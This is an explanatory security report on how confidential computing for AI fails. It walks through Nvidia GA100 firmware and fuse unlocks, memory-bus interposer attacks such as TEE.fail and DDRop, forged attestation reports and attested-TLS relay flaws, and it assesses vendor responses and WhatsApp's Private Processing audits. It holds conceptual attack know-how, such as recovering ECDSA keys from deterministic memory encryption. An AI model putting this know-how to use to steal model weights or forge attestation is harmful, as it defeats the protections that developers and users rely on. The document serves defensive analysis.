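A mining card provides better evidence of how well Nvidia's firmware and fuses resist a determined owner. In 2021 Nvidia put the GA100, the same chip as in the A100, into the CMP 170HX, a card for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia sharply restricted the card's computing power and made only 8 or 10 GB of its memory available. After Ethereum abandoned mining, second-hand prices fell to between $400 and $500, according to King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026). Anyone who could lift the restrictions would have a cheap AI accelerator.

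In June 2026 Jon Pry of Arizona State University published *A Canary in the Crypto Mine*, which described a flaw in the GA100's security coprocessor. According to King of Computer Media, a program signed by Nvidia copied data from the host without checking that it fitted the space reserved for it. The program's safeguard against such overflows compared memory with a reference value that the same overflow could overwrite. Pry gained control of code running with the coprocessor's highest privileges and used it to override the card's limits. He did this entirely in software, without Nvidia's signing keys and without opening the card.

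The signature check worked as intended and established that the program came from Nvidia, but the program had a bug. Pry's changes survived resetting the card and reinstalling the driver.

In September, at a conference in Darmstadt, Krohn (2026) presented *FACEB13D exploit*, another way to get the same card's full computing power and 64 GB of memory. Nvidia ships production and test versions of its GA100 firmware, each encrypted with a different key. The encryption on the test version left visible patterns, and its key was a simple rearrangement of a well-known constant, so Krohn's team was able to guess the key. They could then read the code, and they found an overflow in a signed loading program. Their description resembles Pry's, and the two may have used the same flaw.

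Guessing the test key exposed code that Nvidia had meant to keep secret, which made the flaw easier to find. It did not let anyone sign firmware for production chips. If a vendor relies on its firmware staying secret, it loses that protection for every card at once when such a key gets out.

In November, Kate (2026) reported in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* that a hardware flaw let her blow fuses of her choice with voltage glitching, the method used earlier on AMD's Secure Processor. A blown fuse is permanent, so a careful designer makes each one remove a permission, but blowing certain fuses on the GA100 lifts restrictions instead. Ernicke, in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU*, reports that she unlocked the full 80 GB of memory on nine of the ten cards she examined. Her cards ran about 1.2 times as fast as an ordinary A100 because she could also turn on working parts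 of the chip that Nvidia disables in the A100.

Kate reported the flaw to Nvidia's security team before she published. Another researcher had found it independently, which suggests that more than one capable hobbyist could find it.

The researchers differ on where Nvidia placed the limits. Krohn's team concluded from tests with an A100 engineering sample that the VBIOS, not fuses, imposed them. King of Computer Media describes fuses that record the limits and firmware that enforces them. Kate's results fit that description better. She credits the earlier software methods with most of the progress but needed to change fuses to remove the remaining restrictions.

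All three removed product restrictions from cards they owned. None took a customer's data or forged an attestation report, and the GA100 has no confidential computing. But a dishonest cloud operator is in a similar position, because it also owns the hardware and wants the chip to do something its vendor has forbidden.

### What carries over to Hopper and Blackwell

According to King of Computer Media, Pry's paper warns that confidential computing on the H100 and Blackwell also relies on highly privileged firmware, and that a comparable flaw could let the host break the isolation. The general warning is sound, but this particular flaw probably does not affect those GPUs, because Nvidia changed how the GPU starts.

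On GPUs of the A100's generation, SEC2 starts first and runs a signed program called Booter, which loads the GSP's software. Pry and Krohn both gained access through a signed loading program of this kind. According to the Linux kernel documentation, Hopper and Blackwell have no Booter and do not use SEC2 for this part of the start-up. The FSP does this instead, and the driver has fewer steps to manage.

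Newer GPUs still have SEC2. Gu and colleagues describe the H100's version as a redesigned processor that probably produces the attestation report and has sole access to the Device Identity Key. They also found signs in Nvidia's driver that, from Blackwell on, SEC2 can also start the GSP, which doesn't match the kernel documentation. Nvidia may support more than one startup sequence. On the newer GPUs, the FSP, the GSP and SEC2 all run signed, closed firmware, which could contain the sort of memory error that Pry found. Pry recommends that customers ask vendors for a firmware analysis that covers data copied in directly from the host, because ordinary checking tools tend to miss such copies.

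The new start-up sequence offers less reassurance about Kate's attack, which targeted the fuse circuit. The FSP replaced the old loading programs, but the kernel documentation does not indicate whether Nvidia also changed the fuse circuit or how a Hopper GPU behaves when its voltage drops. Kate demonstrated her attack only on the GA100. Someone would have to test an H100 to find out whether blowing extra fuses can weaken its security settings. Even if it can, the ability to blow a fuse would not automatically reveal a key stored in other fuses.

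Nvidia's threat model, as Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it, includes "basic physical attacks" and excludes "sophisticated" ones, but they do not say which category a voltage fault belongs to.

The effects of a successful attack on a Hopper or Blackwell GPU would depend on what it compromised. If an attacker took over the GSP's main software after start-up, the weights in that GPU's memory would be at risk, and the attestation report might still list only genuine firmware. Nvidia could fix the flaw in a new version, and verifiers could reject the old one. An update would also deal with a copied attestation key, as on Intel's chips, but not with a copied Device Identity Key.

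None of the researchers discussed above reports extracting a device key from a Hopper or Blackwell GPU, or from Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. This is modest evidence that the keys are safe. Gu and colleagues studied the H100 mainly through its drivers and traffic, and did not attack the fuses. The people who opened up the GA100 had cheap cards they could afford to ruin and an immediate reward for success. An H100's much higher price keeps most hobbyists away, but would not deter an operator hoping to copy a model worth many times the price of the card.

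If such a theft were discovered, Nvidia could respond more precisely than AMD. Each GPU has its own device identity certificate, and the verifier checks its status with the OCSP service, so Nvidia can revoke one chip without affecting the rest. The verdict also includes an identifier for each GPU, so a developer with a trustworthy list of the operator's GPUs can check reports against that list, as with AMD's processors.

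## Memory bus devices: TEE.fail, DDRop and the limits of memory encryption

A server's main memory is on separate modules that anyone can unplug after opening the case, whereas a GPU's memory sits inside the chip package. The developer's weights pass through these modules on their way to the GPU, and the Intel enclaves that sign attestation reports keep their working data there. Between 2024 and September 2026, researchers broke confidential computing at least five times by altering a memory module or by placing an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and the processor.

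The attacks work without breaking the encryption itself, because Intel and AMD left out two protections that would have made encrypting a whole server's memory much slower.

### Repeated values and old copies

A server processor encrypts each small block of data before sending it to a memory module. It mixes the block's address into the calculation, so in simplified form

C = E(K, a, P)

where K is the key, a is the physical address, P is the data and C is the ciphertext that travels to the module. The same data at two addresses gives two different ciphertexts. But as Sakurai explains, the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

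Suppose a confidential VM uses one memory address to record whether a certain customer may use the model, and rewrites the record after every request. An interposer on the memory bus, the connection between processor and memory, might read the following ciphertexts (real ones are longer).

| Write | What the VM stores | What the interposer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | allowed | 7F3A |
| 2 | blocked | C921 |
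| 3 | allowed | 7F3A |
| 4 | blocked | C921 |

The attacker can't decrypt 7F3A but can see that writes 1 and 3 were identical. If the attacker was that customer and got an answer after write 1, then 7F3A must mean "allowed" and C921 "blocked". After that, the attacker can read this record without the key.

A dictionary like this works only for data with few possible values, which Intel calls "low entropy data" in its announcement on TEE.fail. The weights are safe from it in practice because the processor encrypts 16 bytes at a time, enough for eight weights in a common format, and there are far too many possible combinations to list. A whole cryptographic key is also impossible to guess, but keys are easier to attack because software often processes them a few bits at a time.

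The other missing protection is freshness, the assurance that data read from memory is the latest version written. After write 4 the customer is blocked. If an attacker who can change the memory puts 7F3A back, the processor decrypts it to "allowed". The processor doesn't detect the replacement because 7F3A is real data that the VM stored at that address earlier.

### Why Intel gave up the older design

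SGX on Intel's earlier consumer processors had both protections. Its encryption used a value that changed with every write, so "allowed" was encrypted differently each time it was written. The processor also stored a counter and an authentication tag for each small piece of memory, which let it detect an old copy. To prevent an attacker from replacing the counter along with the data, SGX protected these counters with further counters, in a tree whose root stayed on the chip.

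These checks take time because, to read one piece of data, the processor may have to fetch several counters and check each against the one above it. The counters and tags also take up memory.

That was acceptable while SGX protected only a small region. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up the older design to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. If the processor protects memory in 64-byte pieces, their number rises from about 8 million to 17 billion. In a tree where each node covers eight nodes below it, the larger memory needs about four more levels, which further slows any read that has to check every level. This would slow an AI server, which moves weights through its memory in bulk, more than a laptop that used SGX to protect a password.

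Intel has since discontinued the consumer version, partly for performance reasons, according to Sakurai. TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version all use deterministic encryption without freshness. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, the encryption hardware worked as its designers intended, but they had assumed that the wires between processor and memory could be trusted.

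### BadRAM, Battering RAM and WireTap

Vendors can no longer argue, as they could for years, that attacks on the memory bus are too expensive to worry about. MemBuster, an earlier attack on SGX, needed equipment worth about $170,000, while BadRAM, published in December 2024, cost less than $10.

BadRAM exploited a small chip on each memory module that reports the module's size when the server starts. heise online's *BadRAM* explains that no digital signature protects this information and that some manufacturers leave out the standard's write protection. The researchers made a module report a false size, so that two addresses led to the same physical memory. SEV-SNP guarded one address, but the hypervisor could use the other to copy the encrypted data and put it back later. According to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*, the researchers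 could fake attestation reports and insert a backdoor into any VM that SEV protected.

The attacker needs access to a memory module only once, and heise online reports that altered BIOS code might achieve the same thing. The remedy is to check at start-up whether two addresses lead to the same memory location, instead of trusting the module. *Rogue Memory*, the researchers' own website, says Intel already did this for TDX and for SGX on servers. AMD added protection through a firmware update.

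Battering RAM bypassed the start-up check in 2025 with an interposer that cost about $50. The interposer passes everything through unchanged while the server starts, then redirects protected addresses to attacker-controlled memory when the attacker flips a switch (The Hacker News, 2025). On Intel servers, the researchers copied encrypted data from a victim's SGX enclave into their own enclave, where the processor decrypted it. On AMD servers, they recorded the encrypted launch measurement of a legitimate VM and replayed it while starting an altered one, so the Secure Processor issued a valid attestation for the altered VM.

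WireTap, from the same autumn, only observed traffic on the memory bus. Particle.news' *WireTap Attack Steals Intel SGX Attestation Keys via DDR4 Interposer* reports that the attack costs under $1,000 and extracts an SGX attestation key in about 45 minutes. The researchers tested the attack against four blockchain networks that let anyone with a suitable machine join. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they advised such networks to stop accepting machines from strangers.

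Battering RAM and WireTap worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory. Newer servers use DDR5, which is faster and has a different command format. On 22 October 2025 Keysight wrote that the weaknesses did not directly apply to DDR5 hardware or to TDX. Six days later Chuang and colleagues published TEE.fail, which intercepted DDR5 memory traffic and broke TDX.

### TEE.fail: a signing key from a fully updated server

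Chuang's team wanted to know whether a hobbyist could afford such an attack on a current server. They built their interposer with simple tools and recorded its signals on an outdated logic analyser. CyberInsider reports that some of the second-hand parts came from Keysight. The old equipment couldn't keep up with DDR5 at full speed, so the team slowed the server's memory.

The team could observe only one of the server's memory channels, while Intel requires at least eight modules, with sixteen channels in all, to run SGX or TDX. To make the secret appear on that one channel, they modified the operating system to control where the enclave's data went and when the enclave ran. The attacker therefore needs control of the host software as well as physical access. A cloud operator has both, but a thief who briefly gets into the building probably has only physical access.

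Their target was Intel's Provisioning Certification Enclave. It holds the provisioning certification key, which certifies the attestation keys for SGX and TDX alike. The enclave signs with ECDSA, a standard signature method. Call the secret key d. For each signature the software picks a new random number k and computes

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

where h is a hash of the message, r is a number that depends on k, and n is a public constant. The finished signature consists of r and s. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the equation to get the secret key:

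d = (s·k − h)·r⁻¹ mod n

The software calculates r by working through k a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to pick one entry from a short table it has prepared. There are only a few possible entries, so the team could build a dictionary of their ciphertexts. During a single signing operation, the interposer recorded the ciphertext of each entry the enclave used, and the team looked these up in the dictionary to recover k.

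Programmers have long known that such code can leak, so they write it in "constant time", meaning that neither its speed nor its memory access pattern depends on the secret. An observer who sees only times and addresses then can't tell which table entry the code picked, but one who sees the ciphertext can, because the encryption is deterministic.

With the provisioning certification key, the team could certify their own attestation keys and use them to sign any SGX or TDX report. As with SGAxe in 2020, the machine was vulnerable even though its "UpToDate" rating was correct. Intel repaired the SGAxe flaw but could not repair this one, because, it told the team, microcode cannot change the memory encryption engine.

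*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the attack takes about 15 minutes and that the team forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, which passed at Intel's highest trust level. The quote could pass because checking the software measurements is the customer's job, and a real attacker would fill in the ones the customer expects.

### What the team did with it

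BuilderNet, a service that assembles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, uses TDX to stop its server operators from exploiting what they see. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected. They tested this on a copy that was not in live use.

Intel could rewrite its own enclaves to make repeated values look different in memory, for instance by combining each value with a random number before storing it. This would not have protected Secret Network, because the team took the network's key from the network's own enclave, not one of Intel's. Everyone who writes software for a TEE, or libraries that such software uses, would have to take the same precautions.

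On AMD, the team achieved a narrower result, extracting signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential VM with ciphertext hiding available. AMD added this option to its Zen 5 processors to counter earlier attacks in which the hypervisor built such dictionaries, but it has no effect on an interposer, which reads the ciphertext from the wires.

These keys belonged to the VM, and the team did not report copying the AMD key that signs attestation reports. The Secure Processor signs those reports inside the chip using its own memory, whereas Intel's enclaves use the server's main memory. AMD's separate processor is the better design on this point. However, an operator who can take private keys from a developer's VM on an AMD server may still be able to impersonate the VM or decrypt the broker's reply, depending on how the VM's software handles the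 key.

The Hacker News (2025) reported no known use of TEE.fail outside the laboratory. A device that only monitors the memory bus doesn't change what is in memory, so the victim's software would be able to detect little except the slower memory.

### A genuine GPU report for an unprotected machine

The demonstration most relevant to AI developers involved Nvidia's H100-style attestation, although the team did not break into a GPU. They worked with dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running ordinary applications inside TDX. A customer of such an application receives a quote for the confidential VM and a report from the GPU as evidence.

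The GPU's report did not identify the confidential VM that the GPU was serving, so the customer had to rely on software inside the VM to check the VM's GPU and pass on that GPU's report. This is reasonable if the VM is genuine, because the VM's attestation covers the software that does the checking.

With Intel's key the team could fake that part. An operator in their position could receive the customer's nonce on an ordinary, unprotected computer and forward it to another computer that has a properly configured GPU. That computer returns a genuine report. The operator then signs a false TDX quote describing the expected software and sends the customer both the quote and the report. Both signatures are valid, so the customer concludes that they are communicating with one protected machine.

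Chuang and colleagues did this with two applications, one that hosts Jupyter notebooks (interactive documents that data scientists use for programming) and one that gives users access to a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running outside any TEE, so an operator could have read every prompt sent to the language model.

This is Parno's cuckoo attack with a GPU in place of a TPM. Nvidia could make it harder by having the GPU sign something that ties its report to one VM. This would be worth doing because it would stop an operator who has a genuine processor quote and a borrowed GPU report. It would probably not stop someone who has also copied the processor's key, who could put whatever the tie requires into a forged quote. The developer would then depend on the GPU to reject connections from an unprotected VM, but the GPU receives no better evidence about the VM than the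 developer does.

### DDRop: writes that never arrive

TEE.fail could read DDR5 traffic but not change it. DDR5's new command format made Battering RAM's redirection impractical. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) found in *DDRop* that they did not need redirection if they dropped some writes.

Their interposer exploits the memory's error handling. It corrupts a write command on its way to the memory module, which discards the command, and blocks the error alert to the processor. The processor carries on as if the write had succeeded. When it next reads that address, it gets the old contents, which still decrypt correctly because the encryption doesn't track whether data is current.

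The parts for each DDRop device cost $159 when the team made ten, not counting assembly and design. DDRop runs at the memory's normal speed, so it avoids the slowdown that might reveal TEE.fail, and someone can install it in minutes. The attacker needs physical access only once and then works entirely through software, though this requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS. The team suggests three ways to get physical access: using an insider such as a technician who works on the racks, tampering with the server or its memory in transit, or having a government compel the operator to cooperate. The interposer stays in the server, so somebody who opened the case and knew what to look for could find it.

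According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks had only read data. To break integrity, the researchers attacked TDX's page tables, which translate a VM's addresses into locations in physical memory. If the hypervisor could edit a VM's page tables, it could point them at another customer's data, so Intel encrypts the tables and lets only the TDX module, software that Intel signs, change them.

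When the hypervisor provides memory for a new table, the TDX module first fills it with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the memory keeps what the attacker left there earlier, and the processor decrypts this into page-table entries the attacker chose. The method worked every time, and it lets a VM that the attacker controls reach any address in the server's memory.

The researchers used this access in two ways, one of which was to switch on debug mode in another customer's VM. TDX has a debugging function like AMD's, and a setting in the VM's control data normally disables it. The setting is encrypted with the victim's key, so the attacker has to overwrite it blindly. Each attempt succeeds half the time, as in the software attacks on AMD's Reverse Map Table, so the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is more than 99.9 percent.

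The attacker can then copy the victim's whole memory, including any weights in it, and restore the original control data. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status doesn't change. Both vendors built a function that decrypts a customer's memory on request and protected it with a single bit that an attacker can randomise.

The researchers also forged a launch measurement, and this attack did not depend on chance. They started their own VM with software of their choice. The VM's control data is encrypted with the VM's own key, and the false page tables belong to the same VM, so the researchers could write to the data directly. They replaced the VM's measurement with that of a legitimate VM. When their VM requested an attestation report, the TDX module returned a valid report containing the false measurement.

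The rented machine itself signs the false report, as with the forged measurements on AMD servers, so a list of the operator's chips does not protect the developer. The attacker gets no signing key to use elsewhere and has to attack each server separately.

DDRop also interferes with confidential VMs on AMD processors and with SGX on servers, but the published case studies of debug mode and forged measurements concern TDX.

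### What Intel's stronger integrity mode stops

TDX has two integrity modes. The default, logical integrity, mainly records whether a piece of memory belongs to a confidential VM, so the processor can detect when ordinary software has written to it. The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds a tag that the processor calculates from the data with a secret key. If somebody changes the data without that key, the tag no longer matches the data.

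Cryptographic integrity stops the attack on another customer's debug setting. The attacker's VM writes with its own key, and the processor detects the mismatch when it next reads the victim's data with the victim's key. The Hacker News likewise reports that the researchers read a victim's memory only in the default mode.

It doesn't stop the forged measurement, because the attacker stays within memory that belongs to one key. A tag also doesn't show how old the data is, so if a write disappears, the old data and its old tag stay in memory and still match. An integrity check can't detect a device that only listens, as in TEE.fail, because the device doesn't change any data.

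An operator that wants to protect its customers from a single rogue technician should switch on the stronger mode, since it protects data inside VMs that are already running. The mode is of little use to a developer who distrusts the operator itself, because the operator could start a fake VM and trick the developer into sending it the key for the weights, instead of breaking into the real one.

### "Out of scope"

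Intel and AMD have responded to these attacks in much the same way each time. SecurityWeek reports that both companies placed Battering RAM outside their threat models because it needs physical access. Intel also pointed to Total Memory Encryption – Multi-Key, a newer encryption feature in some of its Xeon processors, as additional protection. TDX already uses that feature, and TEE.fail and DDRop both broke TDX. Intel said the TEE.fail research did not change its earlier statement. AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it planned no mitigations for Battering RAM, and it said the same about TEE.fail.

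Nvidia's position is less definite. The TEE.fail team told Intel about the attack in April 2025, Nvidia in June and AMD in August, and Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that all three companies acknowledged the problem. Nvidia distinguishes "basic" from "sophisticated" physical attacks, but a borrowed GPU report is hard to classify as either because an attacker can get one without touching the GPU.

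The vendors have published these exclusions in technical papers for years, but their marketing gives a different impression. In its annual platform security report, Intel (2026) promises "end-to-end protection for sensitive AI workloads". The report also compares how many vulnerabilities Intel and AMD have found in their confidential computing firmware. The count favours Intel, but it covers only firmware and so leaves out weaknesses in the encryption hardware. In 2016, AMD promised protection from a malicious administrator without mentioning administrators who could physically tamper with the server.

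Companies that build on these chips have repeated the promises and sometimes promised more. Besides the organisations it discussed in detail, the Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) counted more than a dozen others whose assurances were "confusing, misleading, or false". HD Moore, a security researcher with over thirty years of experience, told Ars Technica he was surprised that Intel and AMD could call physical access out of scope "when it's the entire point".

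Some companies add their own protections. Meta told Ars Technica that the SEV-SNP servers behind WhatsApp have safeguards that would prevent a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating them. It did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD processors. Cloudflare uses a related AMD feature, SME, to protect its servers' memory against theft. The TEE.fail team did not test SME but noted that its encryption is also deterministic.

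Moore's objection is a fair criticism of the marketing, but it is a little unfair to the engineering. Many customers use confidential computing to protect against other tenants or outside hackers who break into the operator's systems, and these attackers can't plug anything into the server. The exclusion of physical attacks doesn't affect these customers, but it hurts those who bought the product so they wouldn't have to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues bluntly advise them: "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud."

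The vendors are also less consistent than they appear about which attacks they defend against. AMD repaired the Secure Processor flaw that it disclosed in August 2026, although that attack also needs physical access. New firmware was enough for that repair, but protecting the memory bus would require AMD to change the encryption hardware. It seems likely that the cost of a repair, more than any principle, determines which physical attacks vendors fix.

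### No repair for servers already sold

Neither Intel nor AMD mentions a redesigned encryption engine in its replies to TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix. Chuang and colleagues call for more research into encryption that could cover a terabyte of memory without losing the guarantees of early SGX, and they expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Even if Intel or AMD announced a new design now, operators would keep renting out existing servers for years.

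Detection is not much more advanced. The start-up check that defeats BadRAM is in use, but it misses a device that behaves normally until the check is over, and it can't detect one that only reads memory traffic. Software can also monitor for unusually slow memory, but DDRop no longer causes that slowdown.

The remaining defence is the physical security of the building that houses the machine. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services responded to TEE.fail by checking whether a machine is in a secure data centre or by accepting only processors known to be in one. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way for a confidential VM to provide evidence of where it is running.

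## WhatsApp and Apple: how deployed AI services limit their reliance on attestation

The vendors do not plan to fix attacks on the memory bus, so a company that builds a service on their chips has to decide what to require besides a valid attestation report. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, and Apple both promise to process users' AI requests on servers without being able to read them. These services protect a user's messages rather than a developer's model weights, and the user's phone checks the server.

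### What the phone checks

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta's servers can't normally read them. But a language model needs the plain text to summarise a long group chat, and the larger models don't fit on a phone, so Meta sends such requests to a system called Private Processing. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026) describes servers with Nvidia H100 GPUs and AMD processors running SEV-SNP. Meta owns the servers and writes the software, so users need protection from it in both roles.

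The phone first obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that it belongs to a WhatsApp user without showing which one. It then connects through a relay run by Fastly, a network company, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta. Meta's systems choose a confidential VM without knowing who is asking. The VM creates a new key pair and requests a report from AMD's Secure Processor that covers the public key and the phone's nonce. Before sending any messages, the phone makes these checks:

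| What the phone checks | What it compares it with |
|---|---|
| AMD's certificate chain | AMD's root key, built into the app |
| Firmware versions | Minimum versions built into the app |
| The VM's settings, such as debugging | A policy built into the app |
| The nonce and public key | The values used in this connection |
| Measurements of the software | Recent entries signed by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company |
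| Withdrawn software | A list with a signature that expires after 24 hours |

When the VM starts, it checks the GPU against Nvidia's reference values and shuts down if the check fails. The phone does not check the GPU itself, so a forged AMD report would defeat the GPU check too, as the reused GPU report in TEE.fail showed.

The anonymous routing limits what an attacker gains from breaking a single server. Suppose Meta runs 1,000 servers and an employee has compromised one. The employee can read about 0.1 percent of all requests but can't steer a chosen person to that server. Someone who makes 100 requests has about a 10 percent chance of having at least one read. Some features now send traffic straight to the chosen VM once a connection is set up, which may reveal the user's address to Meta. Meta says it limits retries and picks servers at random so that it can't direct a particular user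 to a particular machine.

Approved software can also send information out of the VM. When a question needs current information, the model may write up to five web searches of up to 100 characters each. These leave the VM in plain text and pass through Meta's ordinary servers. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the searches, and users can turn searching off.

### A public record of the software

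A measurement identifies the software on a server, but a phone can't use it to determine whether that software leaks messages. Meta therefore submits a hash of every release to Cloudflare, which signs the hash together with the time and an entry number. The phone won't connect to a server whose software lacks a valid signature. Meta could still release a version that copies messages, but that release would have an entry that researchers could investigate.

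Researchers Meta considers eligible can obtain the program files, the withdrawal lists and the identities of authorised servers. Meta keeps the models and system prompts private and logs only their hashes. It may also hold back a release, typically for up to 90 days, if the release contains a security fix that another company has not yet disclosed.

Two security firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, audited the system in 2025 before its launch. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, the Trail of Bits audit, pointed out that the log depends on Cloudflare's honesty. Cloudflare signs each entry separately, so it could show one researcher a certain version of entry 500 and another researcher a different one. They would have to compare every entry to notice. The auditors suggested linking the entries:

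D(x + 1) = H(D(x), T(x + 1))

where D(x) is the log's fingerprint after entry x, T(x + 1) is the new item and H is a hash function. Two researchers with the same latest fingerprint would then know that they had the same history. Meta replied that rewriting the log would require two companies to cooperate, and its 2026 white paper still describes a simple log.

Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) add in their NCC Group audit, *Security and Privacy Assessment*, that Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp users. Users' main protection against collusion is the damage that discovery would do to those companies' reputations.

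Outsiders also can't compile Meta's source code and get exactly the same VM image. They have to examine the finished program, which takes more work and makes a hidden function easier to miss.

### What the auditors found

Hess and colleagues reported 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Several would have let a Meta employee read messages even if AMD's and Nvidia's hardware had worked perfectly.

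In one case, the VM loaded a configuration file after the processor had measured its software. An employee could have used the file to start a malicious program, and the attestation report would still have matched. The host also supplied unmeasured tables describing the server's hardware. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the host could have used false tables to add fake devices with access to the VM's memory.

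Other flaws were in the attestation checks. The phone took the firmware version from the attestation report without comparing it with AMD's certificate, so compromised firmware could have reported a current version. The report contained no nonce from the phone, so an attacker who broke into one VM and copied its report and key could have used them indefinitely. The VMs did not check Nvidia's GPU attestation.

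Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It left the other eight, which were of low or informational severity, open and gave reasons for each. NCC Group reported 21 findings, and Meta fixed 16 of them.

One of the partly fixed issues was that the phone accepted a report from any genuine AMD processor, wherever it was. Hess and colleagues noted that keys extracted from AMD chips are freely available online and that AMD still issues certificates for those chips. A Meta engineer could have used such a key to pose as a protected server, much like the employee with the bought Milan processor.

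The auditors recommended that Meta issue its own certificates to its servers and stop using processors older than Genoa. They also proposed locked enclosures with numbered seals, and a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the enclosure. Losing power would erase the server's certificate key from memory.

Meta chose a weaker measure. It records a server's chip identity when the server first joins the system, and publishes a hash of each chip's certificate in the Cloudflare log. Researchers can search the log for chips whose keys are known to have leaked. But Hess and colleagues warn that the log doesn't establish where a chip came from or whether anyone has tampered with it. If an employee extracts a chip's key before the server joins, the chip's log entry looks like any other. Meta says a future design will let outsiders verify its servers cryptographically.

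This log is probably among the safeguards Meta had in mind when it told Ars Technica that a TEE.fail attacker could not impersonate its servers. The log helps only if the phone rejects chips that aren't in it. Meta's white paper requires "all expected transparency proofs" but does not mention chip certificates in its list of the phone's checks.

The two audits differ on how much this matters. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered hardware attacks infeasible, given the access, skill and time they require, as long as the log included chip identities. Hess and colleagues were more cautious, and later events support their view. Researchers have since extracted Milan's chip secret with software alone and built memory interposers for the price of a cheap phone.

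### Meta's position on physical attacks

Meta includes physical attacks in its threat model, whereas AMD excludes them. It lists encrypted memory, guarded data centres and anonymous routing as defences, but concedes that protecting against physical access is difficult even with the best controls. It does exclude attackers who collude with its hardware vendors, because a vendor that helped an attacker could defeat the attestation.

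The white paper overstates the hardware's protection in two places. It says memory encryption prevents anyone from inspecting the contents of memory, but TEE.fail recovered signing keys from a VM on an AMD server by recording encrypted memory traffic. It also describes denial of service as the main attack left to a malicious hypervisor under SEV-SNP. By the time Meta revised the paper in October 2026, Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus had each given a malicious host access to a VM's memory or its attestation. Elsewhere in the paper, Meta acknowledges that researchers have bypassed TEEs from the host.

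Meta's promise about unrepaired flaws may matter more to users. If a vendor's flaw weakens the privacy guarantee and no fix is close, the company says it will consider switching Private Processing off. People can do without summaries of unread messages for a month, so Meta can adopt such a policy more easily than a company whose whole business runs inside confidential VMs.

### Genuine evidence on the wrong connection

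In 2026 a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that several designs for attested TLS are vulnerable to a form of Parno's cuckoo attack, in which genuine evidence comes from the wrong machine. TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted internet connections, begins with a handshake in which the two sides exchange keys. These designs deliver the attestation evidence during the handshake, and *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026) argues that this is the wrong time to deliver it.

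Suppose a phone wants to send a secret to a genuine server, and an impostor controls the network between them. In the simplest design, the server's attestation report contains only the phone's nonce. The impostor forwards that report along with the impostor's own encryption key. The phone then encrypts the secret with that key, and the impostor can read it.

A better design puts the server's public key in the report, so the impostor also needs the matching private key. According to Sardar, the impostor could get it if someone outside the TEE supplied the key to the server or if a bug leaked it. The impostor can then use the genuine server's evidence to complete the handshake itself and connect the client to an unprotected machine, even if the key leaked only briefly from a sound one.

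The server can't prevent the redirection by putting a fingerprint of the connection's final encryption key in the evidence, because TLS computes that key from the handshake messages, including the one that carries the evidence. The team used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol, to analyse seven ways of tying evidence to the connection, and none prevented the redirection. *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* concludes that strong binding "may not be possible" if attestation happens only during the handshake.

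Attesting after the handshake avoids this circularity. By then, an impostor between the phone and the genuine server would share different keys with each. If the genuine server's software attests only its own connections, its evidence won't match the phone's connection. This doesn't help if the impostor can control that software or forge the server's reports.

The first public vulnerability record, CVE-2026-33697, concerns CoCoS, a confidential computing system for AI. According to CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, the flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on SEV-SNP and TDX. To exploit it, an attacker must extract the temporary private key used in the handshake. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10 and says no complete workaround exists. It recommends current firmware, stricter checks of the attestation report and, where possible, ordinary certificates for both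 sides.

By September 2026 Sardar's list had grown to 14 published records, including one for Edgeless Systems, a maker of confidential computing software. Three were rated above 9. There are fewer separate flaws than records, since *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* counts three records for CoCoS alone.

Anjuna, another company that sells confidential computing software, accepted the finding but objected to headlines that called the technology's core trust mechanism broken. Its *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke a way of building a protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. That is correct, and it makes the flaw easier to fix, because a software company can replace a protocol without waiting for a new chip. Until it does, a customer who sends the key for its model weights over such a connection can have the weights stolen, just as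 if the hardware had been broken.

The IETF has a working group on attested connections, SEAT, but no finished standard. Sardar's document is an individual draft that the group has not endorsed. An earlier proposal for attestation during the handshake was withdrawn. Its successor changes how the evidence refers to the connection and adds attestation after the handshake. *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* objects that the new reference still contains no secret shared by the two sides. Attestation after the handshake may stop the attack, but it would make attestation during the handshake unnecessary.

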